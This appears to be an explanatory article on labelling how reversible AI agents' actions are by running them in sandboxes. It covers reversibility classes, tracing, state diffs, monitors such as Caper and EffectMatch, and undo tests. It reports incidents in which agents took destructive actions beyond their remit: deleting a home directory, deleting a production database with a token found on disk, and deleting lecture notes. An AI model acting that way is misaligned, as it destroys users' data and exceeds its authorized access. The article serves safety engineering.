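# Labelling the reversibility of AI agents' actions by running them in sandboxes

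## What a reversibility label says, and two ways to obtain one

A reversibility label records how fully an AI agent's action can be undone. Developers can train a model on labelled examples of agent behaviour so that it asks before taking actions that are hard to undo and proceeds with the rest. Usually a person, a model or a written rule assigns the label from a description of the action. Developers can instead run the action in an isolated copy of the environment, try to undo it there, and base the label on the result. The two methods can produce different labels for the same action.

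### Agents, tool calls and sandboxes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. A tool call is one request from the agent to a program or service, including the request's arguments, such as an instruction to delete a particular file or send a particular email. The model only writes the request, and other software carries it out whether or not the model has correctly predicted the effects.

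In July 2026 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran a command that deleted files in the home directory of a user, Matt Shumer, before he stopped it partway. According to the AI Incident Database, a sub-agent had reportedly set the variable that names that directory to the wrong value. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of such reports. In the most common case, the agent had full access and no sandbox, and the model deleted the real home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary one. The command, `rm -rf`, is ordinary and would have done no harm if run on the temporary directory.

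Developers already train models to avoid such mistakes. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as losing data or making unauthorized transactions.

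Labels that describe the effect of a call could cover many kinds of mistake, while a reward for respecting one user's edits covers only one. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four effect types. A "pure" tool computes from its arguments, a "read" tool looks at something, a "write" tool makes a change that a later call can correct, and a "destructive" tool removes data, reaches other people or moves money. The agent must propose each destructive call and wait for the user to confirm it. Given the types, a program can replay an agent's calls and count violations without human marking. On one test set, the base model, before the paper's training, made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends.

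Small models then learned the rule for the tools they were trained on, but only partly for new ones. A model that never saw the effect types learned to ask based on the names of particular tools. In the same experiments, targeted positive examples changed the behaviour they showed and little else, which suggests that the rest of the training data would not correct the effect of a wrong label.

A useful label has to pick out the calls that justify interrupting the user. Having the agent ask before everything would be simpler, but Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shall We Approve?* that frequent prompts slow people down and wear out their attention. They also cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission requests.

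Wu and colleagues also built a system, Caper, that shows what the second method of labelling needs. Caper handles shell commands, the typed instructions a coding agent uses to operate a computer. It runs each command in a sandbox, an environment isolated from real systems. The sandbox is a container, which has its own files and processes, and its network connection is switched off. Before running a command, Caper takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the environment's state. After the command runs, a separate language model reads a report of what it did. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it discards the altered container and starts a new one from the snapshot.

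### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) presents a five-class scale and suggests a rule of conduct for each class.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing: the call changes no outside state within the declared boundary | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | The actor writes back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has observed | Go ahead, then report it |
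| R2 | Compensable | The actor takes a further step, at a limited cost that it can know beforehand, and the result is close enough for the responsible party to accept | Ask first, unless a budget agreed in advance covers the cost |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort; the class also takes in changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask every time |
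| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing suffices: the call disclosed information, destroyed something for good, or had another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously |

A person may still authorize an R4 action. The rule only keeps the agent from taking it alone.

R1 means that the earlier state can be restored, while R2 means that a further action can compensate for an effect without erasing it, as a refund does for a payment. Waghmare and Sufi note that a refund button does not show that the remaining consequences are bounded, so they require an R2 label to state what the compensation costs and which remaining consequences are acceptable.

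R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. The full earlier state must have been saved, either in a version history the actor can reach or in a copy made before the call. The actor must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two, since it may preserve every old value but give the agent no way to restore one.

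The class describes a call that succeeds as requested, so the scale does not cover tools that malfunction. A call's worst effect determines its class, and a call that matches no rule gets R4. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 is less uniform than the neighbouring classes, because it combines cases where recovery needs a human with whole categories of change that the rules assign to it. For example, revoking a colleague's access is R3 even if the agent restores it perfectly a second later. Anyone who labels calls by testing them has to decide whether the test result or the rule takes precedence in such a case.

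Reversibility is separate from severity. Deleting the only copy of a shopping list is irreversible but trivial, while shutting down a hospital's booking system for an hour can do serious harm even if every appointment is restored. A reversibility label cannot replace a judgement of how much damage a call may do, or of whether the agent had permission to make it.

### The same call under four labels

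Suppose that a customer-support agent sends the call `delete_customer(4812)`. Four invented companies run the same software with different settings.

At the first company, the software keeps deleted records in full in a recycle bin for thirty days, and the agent's own account has the authority to restore them. No outsider has noticed anything, so the call is R1 during those thirty days.

At the second company, the call removes the record from the live system, and only a database administrator can open the backup that still holds it. The agent cannot restore the record without that person, so the call is R3.

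The third company keeps no copy at all, which makes the call R4.

The fourth company has a recycle bin like the first, but its software emails the customer to confirm the closure before it removes the record. The agent can restore the record exactly, but the customer has read that the account is gone and may have signed up with a competitor. The third condition for restoration fails, so the call can't be labelled R1. If the email counts as a disclosure, the label is R4.

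All four agents sent the same 21 characters. Nothing in them would let a reader, human or machine, tell the four cases apart.

The definitions are also weakest in the fourth case. Under Waghmare and Sufi's published rules, intentionally delivering content to outsiders is R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. A notification that is only incidental to another change doesn't count, and the change is classified by itself. The confirmation email is arguably incidental, since the agent requested only a deletion. That would lower the fourth company's call to R1, although it plainly fails the third condition. Waghmare and Sufi say that this boundary needs clearer guidance. For training data, the stricter reading, which counts the email, looks better because the looser one would teach an agent that a message to a customer has no lasting effect worth considering.

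Other scales treat the same email differently. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. An "idempotent" action leaves the world unchanged. A "reversible" action has an exact inverse, so running the action and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. A "compensable" action has no exact inverse, but some further action leads to an acceptable state. An "irreversible" action has no compensation at a tolerable cost. The paper traces the scheme to databases, where the "saga" pattern of the 1980s splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with a step that offsets it. A sent email is compensable on this scale, because the agent can send a correction. Kovalenko and Redchych class it as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message.

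The disagreement is about who must be satisfied with the repair, not about what an email does. Zhai and colleagues require the repaired state to be acceptable under the user's revised instructions, while Waghmare and Sufi require the party responsible for the call to accept the difference. Neither definition requires the customer who received the email to be satisfied.

The second company's backup raises another problem for the four-class scale. An exact inverse exists, but the agent cannot perform it. The definition of a reversible action does not mention who has the authority to perform the inverse, but R3 preserves that information.

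### Judged labels and observed labels

The five classes define what a label means. They leave open how anyone finds out which one applies.

A judged label is one that a person, a model or a written rule assigns without running the call, based on a belief about what the call does. The most familiar examples come from the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It lets a tool's author declare four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside a closed domain. If the author omits a hint, the default is the riskier answer. The hints describe the tool as a whole, not individual calls. The protocol requires programs to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted source, because a dishonest author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

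Hints can also mislead when the tool's author is honest. Suppose the author declares `delete_customer` destructive and confined to the company's own system. Waghmare and Sufi's rule for converting hints into classes then assigns it R3 at all four companies, though R3 is correct only at the second. The rule cannot assign R2 for any combination of hints.

More elaborate rules can account for some of the environment. In *POLAR*, by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), a human expert writes down which tool undoes each tool in a domain, and under what conditions. The program looks up these rules, checks the conditions against the current state and scores each proposed undo step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the expert's confidence in the rule. A compensation scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is a loss such as a cancellation fee, and an external side effect scores zero. The whole sequence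 gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. These scores are much more informative than a yes-or-no hint, and they can distinguish the first company from the third if the expert's rules cover the recycle bin. But the program never performs the undo, and Kang and colleagues describe the resulting sequence as a hypothesis rather than proof that recovery will work.

Models can also judge calls in bulk. Anthropic's study of agent use had its model Claude classify 998,481 sampled tool calls based on the surrounding conversation, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry gives R4 to 115 of 536 tools, or 21.5%. These figures need not conflict, because the study counts calls, among which repeated file edits weigh heavily, while the registry counts tools and labels each by its broadest effect. Both rely on judgement. Claude could not see the systems behind the calls,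 and Anthropic could not tell whether a trade that Claude ordered went through. The registry labels are drafts prepared with AI assistance, and when Sufi reviewed a selection with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched them.

An observed label comes from running the call and testing whether the earlier state can be restored. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to clear out build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `clean` deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile. In one of the example's two workspaces, it removes only the `build` folder, which the second half of the command regenerates. In the other, it removes the source code and the project's history. The command's text is identical in both cases, but running it in a sandbox shows which files disappear.

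That evidence covers one execution in one environment. This limit is acceptable for Caper, because it runs each command in the same workspace where the changes will take effect. It is a bigger problem for a training set, because the model will later act in environments that nobody tested. An example that labels `delete_customer(4812)` as R1 without mentioning the recycle bin is of little use, and it contradicts any example that labels the same call as R4. The record of an observed label therefore has to include the environment and the actor's permissions along with the call.

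The sandbox also has to match the real system in the ways that affect recovery. If a tester runs the second company's deletion with an administrator's rights, the record comes back and the tester wrongly labels the call R1. At the fourth company, a sandbox with no network blocks the confirmation email, and the record returns from the bin intact. Caper would at least log the attempted connection. The customer's reaction is an outside effect, a consequence beyond the sandbox, and a tester who cannot establish it should mark the call unresolved.

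Restoring the snapshot also can't prove that an action is reversible, because it brings back customer 4812 at all four companies, including the third, where the real system keeps no copy. The test has to use a recovery procedure that the agent would actually have, such as the recycle bin's restore command, and compare the result with the snapshot.

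## Running the call and recording what changed

Before testing whether an agent can undo a call, the tester has to find out what the call did. The tester sets up a copy of the environment, saves its state, runs the call there under observation, and compares the new state with the saved one to get a list of differences, called the state diff. Caper, Wu and colleagues' system for approving shell commands, takes all of these steps, and a labeller could reuse most of it.

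### Preparing the starting state

A sandbox run can reveal damage only if the sandbox contains the things the call would damage. `make clean` deletes nothing in an empty folder, and a command that drops database tables looks harmless if the test database has none. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the command `make migrate` ran the database update that the user wanted and also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which would not have happened with an empty test database.

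To be realistic, the copy also needs a home directory with settings and dummy credentials, because agents can do harm outside the project they are working on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 207 cases, both reported incidents and demonstrated exploits, in which coding agents misused files. Of these, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, to system files, the user's other files or secrets such as passwords.

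Leftovers from earlier tests cause the opposite problem, because they can look like effects of the current call. Zhong and colleagues start every run of their benchmark in a fresh directory that contains the task's files. A tester can also check the preparation by running a call whose effect is known. Wu and colleagues did this for 102 small projects, each containing a tool that secretly destroys a file. They ran every tool and confirmed that the file was intact beforehand and damaged afterwards.

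### Saving the state before the call

The state after a call doesn't show what was there before. A file with unfamiliar content may be new, or it may have replaced something valuable. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, logs creating a file and overwriting one with the same kind of entry, and the two differ only in a field that points to the path's previous content.

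When an R1 label relies on a copy made for the purpose, Waghmare and Sufi require the system to confirm that the copy exists before the call runs. In their file tests, when no copy was available, the system labelled the edit R4 instead and withheld it.

The simplest snapshot is a full copy of the files. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, copied a 250 MB workspace before installing a Python package, which raised the average time from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Caper saves its container as a stack of layers, each holding only what changed since the layer below. A snapshot takes a median of 347 milliseconds and adds a 407-byte layer.

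Both methods save files but not the memory of running programs. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets out when saving only files is enough. Each action must run as a fresh process, and that process and any others it starts must end completely. Later actions must not depend on a background service, an open network connection, a live shell session or an interpreter's memory. Everything that needs to be kept must be in designated folders, and the agent's conversation and progress must be stored outside the sandbox. A tool that edits a file and exits meets these conditions, but a call that changes the settings of a running server may not.

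When the conditions fail, the snapshot must also include memory, saved at the same moment as the files. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that restoring only the files leaves a running program with file contents in memory that are no longer on disk, while restoring only the memory resumes the program with files that have changed since it last read them. Either mismatch could make a later call fail for reasons unrelated to the call itself.

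CRIU, a common tool for saving the contents of memory, writes a group of running processes to disk so that they can resume later. *Planarian* (2026) pairs a CRIU checkpoint with a file-system snapshot. Other systems save a whole virtual machine, which captures everything inside it but takes longer.

### Running the call under tracing

Caper switches off the network, gives each command a time limit, and caps the container's memory and number of processes. It withholds the output from the agent until the approver, the model that reads the report, has decided.

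Isolation protects real systems and makes the diff easier to interpret. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested changing an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting service, and then reading it back. When they altered the issue's title by a separate route, the comparison showed the mismatch but not which request had caused it. Nobody else writes to a private copy, so the tester can attribute most changes to the call.

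Caper watches the command with `strace -f`. To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, a program has to make a request to the operating system, known as a system call. `strace` logs these calls, and the `-f` option extends the log to every process that the command starts. Caper records process creation, file operations, network calls and output that the user would see. The tracing itself adds a median of 14 milliseconds.

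A trace records events that leave no change behind. In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and was supposed to check its dependencies. The script read the credentials file `.env`, printed 165 bytes, and repeatedly tried to connect to outside addresses, but the connections failed because the sandbox had no network. No file changed, so a tester who compared only files might have labelled the call R0. The trace shows a possible disclosure of credentials, which would be R4. It can't show what would have happened if the connections had succeeded, so the label should be unresolved.

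### From raw trace to state diff

Most of a trace is irrelevant. Programs load shared libraries, check language settings and look up the same file details repeatedly, and the trace of the dependency script was 165 KB. To measure this background noise, Caper runs a probe once when the container starts and records the accesses that the shell, the program loader and the tracer make by themselves. It then subtracts these from each trace by count. If the probe opened a settings file once and the command's trace contains three openings, two remain. A plain list of files to ignore would have removed all three, including any that mattered.

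Caper detects lasting changes to files by comparing the workspace before and after the run. The comparison also picks up irrelevant differences, such as new timestamps, so the tester must declare which differences count. For the version-control system Git, Waghmare and Sufi compare the latest commit on the branch, the staged changes, the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge. They leave out timestamps, unreferenced objects and the reflog, which records where each branch has pointed. For SQLite databases, they compare the table definitions and rows but not the layout of the file on disk.

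Such exclusions are necessary, but each one can hide a real effect. For example, people often use the reflog to recover lost commits, and a comparison that excludes it would miss a command that erased it. A tester who cares about recovery should probably include the reflog.

The tester also has to choose between recording net changes and recording individual events. Zhong and colleagues give an example with a folder `a` that contains files `x`, `y` and `z`. An agent empties `x`, writes new content into it, deletes `y`, renames `x` to `y`, creates a folder `c`, and moves `a` into `c` as `b`. YoloFS correctly summarises the net result as a renamed folder in which `x` is gone and `y` has changed, but the summary doesn't show that the agent deleted the original `y` and replaced it with another file.

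Zhang and colleagues point out that two writes can cancel each other, leaving two events and an empty net diff. For a reversibility label, it's safer to keep both records, because the net diff shows what a recovery procedure has to restore, and the events show whether the environment passed through a state that an outsider could have seen. If a call publishes a page and takes it down a second later, the net diff is empty, but someone may have read the page.

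### Caper's effects report

Caper condenses all this into an effects report for the approver. Each lasting file change, connection attempt and piece of visible output becomes a short structured record. For small text files, the record includes the changed lines. These matter because a list of files makes a deletion obvious but may show an overwrite only as a change in size. Caper also reports when a command reads a protected file such as `.env`, even if nothing else happens. If the output contains something that looks like a password or key, the report gives its type but not its value.

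The report also links effects to possible sources. When a process prints or sends data, Caper lists the relevant files that the process had read earlier and marks the basis of the link as "same actor, read before consequence". A process that read a credential and then opened a connection may have sent the credential or something else, so the link is a reason to examine the call more closely when labelling it, but doesn't establish that a disclosure took place.

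In tests on a benchmark of coding tasks, Caper's reports had a median size of 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw traces. Caper aims for at most 4 KB and never exceeds 8 KB. When a report is too long, Caper first groups source files by folder, then replaces them with counts, and finally summarises the file changes. It always keeps the number of events it observed, included and left out, and whether the command finished or ran out of time, so that readers don't mistake a shortened report for a complete one. A labeller has less need for brevity and can store the full trace with the report, in case later labelling rules depend on something the report omitted.

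### What each instrument can detect

Caper combines several instruments because each has gaps that another can fill.

| Instrument | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File comparison | Net changes to files in the compared folders | Reads, network use, intermediate states and changes in other folders |
| System-call trace | File access, new processes and connection attempts by the command and the processes it starts | Work that an already running server does for the command |
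| Database audit records | Writes to monitored tables, including those that the database makes automatically | Writes to other tables and effects outside the database |
| Process checkpoint | Memory, open files and running processes at one moment | What happened between checkpoints, and what a difference in memory means |
| Network log | Attempted connections and their destinations | What the receiving system did with a request |

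The gap in system-call tracing matters for business software. When an agent updates a customer record, the program it runs usually sends a message to a database server that was already running. A trace of that program contains the message but not the changes to the rows, because the server makes them. To see those changes, the tester needs records from the database itself.

### The observation boundary

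The observation boundary is the set of files, tables, processes and channels whose changes the instruments can detect. An empty diff means only that nothing changed inside this boundary, so something outside it may have changed. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent builds a program containing a malicious component, and the build quietly alters the user's shell settings. A comparison limited to the project folder would miss this change. YoloFS would record it because all of the agent's file operations pass through YoloFS, wherever the files are.

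Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an application approves one database change, setting the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", and an agent sends the corresponding update. The database contains a trigger, a stored rule that runs extra commands whenever a certain table changes. The trigger adds a row that nobody requested to a table of notifications. The database reports success, and anyone who checks the invoice finds it marked as paid.

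Their system, EffectMatch, compares the approved outcome *A* with the observed outcome *E*:

- *A* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}
- *E* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification for invoice 4711}

Both are multisets, meaning that two identical writes count as two. The comparison has three possible results:

- **Exact:** the evidence covers every change within the boundary, and *E* equals *A*.
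- **Diverged:** the evidence covers every change within the boundary, and *E* differs from *A*.
- **Indeterminate:** nobody can establish that the evidence covers every change.

The invoice update has diverged. If EffectMatch could not verify that it was monitoring every relevant table, the result would be indeterminate, no matter how many records it had collected.

To establish coverage, EffectMatch must either observe or block every route by which the call could cause a lasting effect. In the PostgreSQL database, these routes include direct writes, triggers, stored functions, links to other databases, and features that reach the host computer or the network. If EffectMatch finds a route that it can neither observe nor block, it does not run the call.

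It then handles the invoice update as follows:

1. It locks the monitored tables so that nothing else can change them, and begins a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel.
2. It runs the update inside the transaction. Recording triggers on the monitored tables log every write, including those made by other triggers.
3. It forces any checks that the database had postponed to the end of the transaction to run immediately, since they can cause further writes.
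4. It compares the recorded changes with the approved outcome and finds the extra notification.
5. It cancels the transaction, which leaves the invoice pending and the notifications table empty.

In tests on public database tasks, EffectMatch monitored 11 to 13 tables per task, including tables the task had no reason to touch. Monitoring the extra tables is essential because a tester who chooses what to monitor by reading a call about invoices will look only at the invoices and miss changes elsewhere.

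Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when evidence is missing. The full system rejected all 20 runs that contained an extra write. When they removed that write from the observed outcome, all 20 runs appeared to match the approval, and the database saved the unwanted change. The comparison worked correctly in both cases, but its input was incomplete in the second.

A boundary can also change during a test. In another 20 runs, the experimenters gave the agent's database account a new permission after the initial check. EffectMatch caught this every time by checking the permissions again at the end, while a version that relied only on the initial check let all 20 runs through. Together, the two checks add a median of about 15 milliseconds to a small database operation.

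This approach works best in an environment the tester controls. Someone has to register the tables, triggers and functions in advance, and EffectMatch rejects configurations it does not recognise. PostgreSQL numbers new rows using counters called sequences, and cancelling a transaction does not reset them. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude sequences from their claim that nothing remains. A labeller might reasonably ignore a skipped row number, but should record the decision.

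EffectMatch's results can't serve as reversibility labels, because a diverged call may be easy to undo and an exact one may have destroyed the only copy of a file with full approval. Labelling reversibility does require the same complete evidence, though. If the result is indeterminate, the tester does not know what a recovery procedure would have to restore, and the label should be unresolved. The comparison with *A* also exposes effects that the obvious recovery procedure would miss. For example, setting invoice 4711 back to "pending" reverses the requested change but leaves the notification in place.

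### The cost of testing many calls

Caper adds about 0.5 seconds to a command that it allows and 1.5 seconds to one that it blocks, not counting the time the approver takes to decide. Most of the difference is the 972 milliseconds it takes to restore the snapshot. A labeller has to reset the environment after every test, so the 1.5-second figure applies. That would add about 42 hours to 100,000 calls run one after another.

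DeltaBox, the system by Dong and colleagues, makes the reset much faster by saving only what changes. An agent's individual steps change very little, on average about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the memory in the team's coding tasks. For files, DeltaBox freezes the current top layer and puts an empty one above it to receive new writes, so going back only requires switching layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the running process and creates a new process from it. The two share memory until one writes to it.

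DeltaBox restores a saved state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. On the same tasks, E2B and CubeSandbox, which save whole virtual machines, took 425 and 644 milliseconds. At these speeds, 100,000 resets would take about three minutes with DeltaBox and almost twelve hours with E2B. DeltaBox saves a state in 10.83 milliseconds, usually while the agent is waiting for its language model. Replaying recorded calls involves no such wait, so saving adds to the run time, but a labeller needs to save each starting state only once. DeltaBox can create up to 64 copies of a state at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per copy, so a tester can try many different calls from the same point.

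Once resets are this fast, observing what each call changed takes longer than resetting the sandbox. At Caper's speeds, tracing 100,000 calls and scanning the workspace after each would take more than two hours, not counting the time the calls take to run. A layered file system could reduce this because the tester could read the diff from the top layer, which already contains the changed files.

Some of DeltaBox's shortcuts are risky for labelling. Its parallel copies share one operating-system kernel, and DeltaBox does not save or restore files outside the task's own folder. A call that changed a system-wide setting could therefore affect parallel and later tests. Such calls need separate virtual machines, which are slower. DeltaBox also has an optional mode that skips the full snapshot for commands on a list of read-only programs. A labeller should leave this mode off, because the list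 is a judgement based on the command's text, and the test is supposed to check that judgement.

After restoring a state, standard CRIU has to save the entire process again at the next checkpoint, even if little has changed. This adds a lot of overhead when the tester runs a sequence of calls, restoring a state, running a call, and saving the result as the starting point for the next one. It doesn't matter when every test starts from the same saved state. *Planarian* describes a method that avoids the full save without modifying CRIU.

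Fast resets also make it practical to run the same call several times. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool whose behaviour depends on time, chance or its surroundings may act differently between runs. If repeated runs from the same snapshot produce different diffs, one run is not enough to support a label. Matching diffs are weaker evidence that the tool behaves consistently, because a tool that deletes files only at the end of the month would behave identically in every run on the same afternoon.

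## Testing whether the change can be undone

Once the tester has the state diff, they can use a round-trip test to check whether the agent or its user could undo the changes. They run the call and then a recovery procedure, and compare the final state with the starting state. The result depends heavily on which recovery procedure they pick, and the most convenient one makes the test worthless.

### Resetting the sandbox is not recovery

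A successful sandbox reset is no evidence that a call is reversible, because sandboxes are built to return to their own snapshots and almost always can. Customer 4812's record, for example, comes back from the snapshot at all four companies. In the training setups that Dong and colleagues describe, the software saves a prepared environment and restores it for each practice run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, checked restored copies of a simulated environment by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from the saved data. All 144 checks on their constructed test cases passed.

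A little notation shows why. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, tested whether agents can undo changes to their own prompts, tools and settings. In their notation, *s* is the state before a change, *m*(*s*) is the state after it, and *w*(*s*) is the information saved beforehand. An undo program *u* has to rebuild the earlier state from the last two:

*ŝ* = *u*(*m*(*s*), *w*(*s*))

In the full version, *u* also gets a receipt for anything the change opened, such as a network connection. The undo succeeds if *ŝ* is equivalent to *s*. If *w*(*s*) is a complete copy of the environment, *u* can return that copy without using *m*(*s*), so the test succeeds for every possible *m*. The result is informative only if *w*(*s*) contains no more than the real system would have saved, and *u* does only what the agent or its user could do.

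*PrecogUI* (2026), a study of agents that operate apps through the screen, separates three operations that people often call "rollback". The agent can press Back, Close or Home; the tester can restart the task; or an emulator can restore a saved checkpoint. Only the first is available to an agent on a user's real phone.

Restoring a saved copy counts as recovery if the deployed system makes one. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the files in an agent's workspace at each step and lets the agent return to an earlier step. If the deployed agent runs with AgentRewind, the tester should use its checkpoints to try to undo the change. AgentRewind covers only the workspace folder, and Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to external services.

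Resetting is still useful for giving every test the same starting point, but the labeller should check that it does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a fixed sequence of calls in a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. At a failure rate of 20%, runs from restored copies differed from the original run in 20 of 24 states, although the hashes matched. The snapshot had not saved the position of the random-number generator. The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, so the labeller should compare a restored copy with the original run to catch such a problem. Otherwise, a recovery could fail in the test for a reason unrelated to the call.

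### Which recovery procedures count

The procedures, saved data and permissions available for undoing a change in deployment can depend on how the change was made. Railway, a cloud hosting company, gave customers 48 hours to restore a storage volume they had deleted in the web dashboard, but volumes deleted through its programming interface were removed at once, with no undo. An AI agent used by PocketOS, a software company, found an access token on disk and deleted the company's database through the programming interface. A test that made the deletion in the dashboard would have wrongly shown that the agent's deletion could be undone.

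Railway did recover PocketOS's data, but customers couldn't count on that. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help with a volume that had disappeared in April 2026, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the interface was permanent. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had lost part of a database asked for the same help PocketOS had received, but was told that these were "two very different scenarios" because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of whole volumes. R4 was therefore the safer label for the interface call, even though Railway's staff could sometimes recover data that the customer could not. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the interface, so the same call would now get a lower class during that window if the agent's token also permits the restore.

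An undo command can also miss some of an agent's changes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that logs each file it creates, changes or deletes and can undo the latest logged operation on request. The log covers only operations that go through the agent's own tools, so it could miss a file that a build script deletes. OpenDev therefore also saves the project in a hidden Git repository at every step that changes files. The tester has to know which of these mechanisms are enabled in the deployed version.

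Sometimes the user can undo an action that the agent can't. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a case from November 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago. The files were recovered through Dropbox, which keeps copies of users' files online. As with the second company's backup, the deletion was R3 if only Baude could open the Dropbox account, but might have been R1 if Claude could have restored the files itself. It makes sense to try the recovery with the agent's permissions first, then with the user's if that fails, and to record which attempt worked.

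### Running the test

Undoing a call often requires information that the call destroys. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of deleting a database, which leaves nothing to rebuild the tables from. Every tool in CoAgent therefore has three parts. The first runs immediately before the change and saves whatever the undo will need, such as a full export of the database. The second makes the change, and the third restores the earlier state on request. CoAgent deletes the saved data when the agent's session commits its work. A recovery that succeeds before the commit would therefore fail after it, so a tester should try both.

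The saved material should also show whether the thing the agent changed existed before the action. In one of Sah and colleagues' examples, an agent sets a timeout to 60 seconds. If the setting was 30 before, the undo program restores the 30, but if the agent created the setting, the program should delete it.

Restoring a saved copy is more reliable than having a model guess the earlier state. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) compared two ways of undoing a change to an agent's prompt. Restoring the saved prompt brought back the original behaviour, to within a margin of one task in 20. An undo written without the saved copy did not, and its agreement with the original agent was about 0.16 lower. If a label assumes that the agent can reconstruct something from memory, the test behind it should therefore require the agent to do so.

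A round-trip test could run as follows:

1. List the recovery procedures that the agent and its user would have, with the permissions each needs and any time limit.
2. Choose the comparison that will decide whether two states are the same.
3. Take a snapshot for the comparison, and keep it out of reach of the recovery procedure. Let the environment make only the backups that the real system would make.
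4. Run the call and record the state diff.
5. Run the recovery procedure with the agent's permissions, under the same tracing as the call. If it fails, repeat the test with the user's permissions.
6. Compare the result with the snapshot.
7. Reset the sandbox for the next test.

The tester should trace the recovery because it can also cause damage. For example, when a Railway customer restores a database backup, Railway removes every backup made after that one. The database may then be exactly as it was, but the customer can no longer restore the newer backups.

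A recovery step can also take effect twice. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) let tool calls succeed but withheld the confirmation from the agent. When the system simply retried after the error, 53% of trials produced a duplicate effect. A refund sent as a recovery step could go out twice in the same way, and a tester who checked only the order's status might miss it.

### Choosing the equality test in advance

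The same recovery can get different labels depending on how the tester compares the restored state with the original. Comparing files byte by byte is strict, comparing a database's rows ignores how its file is laid out, and comparing the text on the screen ignores anything the user can't see. The tester should choose the comparison before seeing the result, because choosing afterwards can let many imperfect recoveries pass.

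Sah and colleagues combine strict and loose comparison rules in EvoUndo. For the parts of the state that a change is declared to affect, the rule depends on the type. For example, the comparison ignores the order of entries in a settings file but checks the order of filters that process a request one after another. Everything else has to match strictly, so a recovery that damages something unrelated fails. The comparison raised no false alarms in 300 control runs in which only details such as timestamps and memory addresses varied.

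Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery for six tools that work with Git or SQLite, a small database program. They ran 16 scenarios with two versions of the text in each, which gave 32 observations. A complete repeat produced identical results. They chose the tools and scenarios to probe particular claims about recovery and used made-up data. The results therefore show ways an undo can go wrong, but not how often it does.

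Committing in Git saves a version of the project to its history. The documented undo for the `git_commit` tool is a "soft reset", which moves the branch back by one commit and leaves the files unchanged. After an ordinary commit, this restored everything that Waghmare and Sufi measured. After a commit that completed a merge, it restored the branch position, the staged changes and the files, but not the markers Git uses to record that the next commit joins two branches. Without those markers, committing again would record an ordinary change instead of a merge. Both recoveries would have passed a test that compared only the files.

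Something similar happens with `git_reset`, which removes changes from the staging area, where Git keeps what will go into the next commit. Adding a file again restores the earlier state if the user hasn't edited the file since staging it, but otherwise stages the newer version. The files on disk are unchanged in both cases, so only a comparison that includes the staging area reveals the difference.

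In SQLite, creating a table and then dropping it restored the original tables and rows, except when the new table used the AUTOINCREMENT option, which stops the database from reusing old row numbers. According to SQLite's documentation, SQLite tracks those numbers in an internal table called `sqlite_sequence`, which it creates if the table doesn't already exist. Dropping the new table left `sqlite_sequence` behind, empty. A tester who compared only the user's tables would call the change R1. Waghmare and Sufi compare all the tables, so the change is at best R2, which allows a small difference if the responsible party accepts it. The same call should leave no extra table in a database that already had an AUTOINCREMENT table, because `sqlite_sequence` would already exist.

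I'd expect few users to care about an empty internal table, but many to care about a lost merge.

### Checking that later work survives

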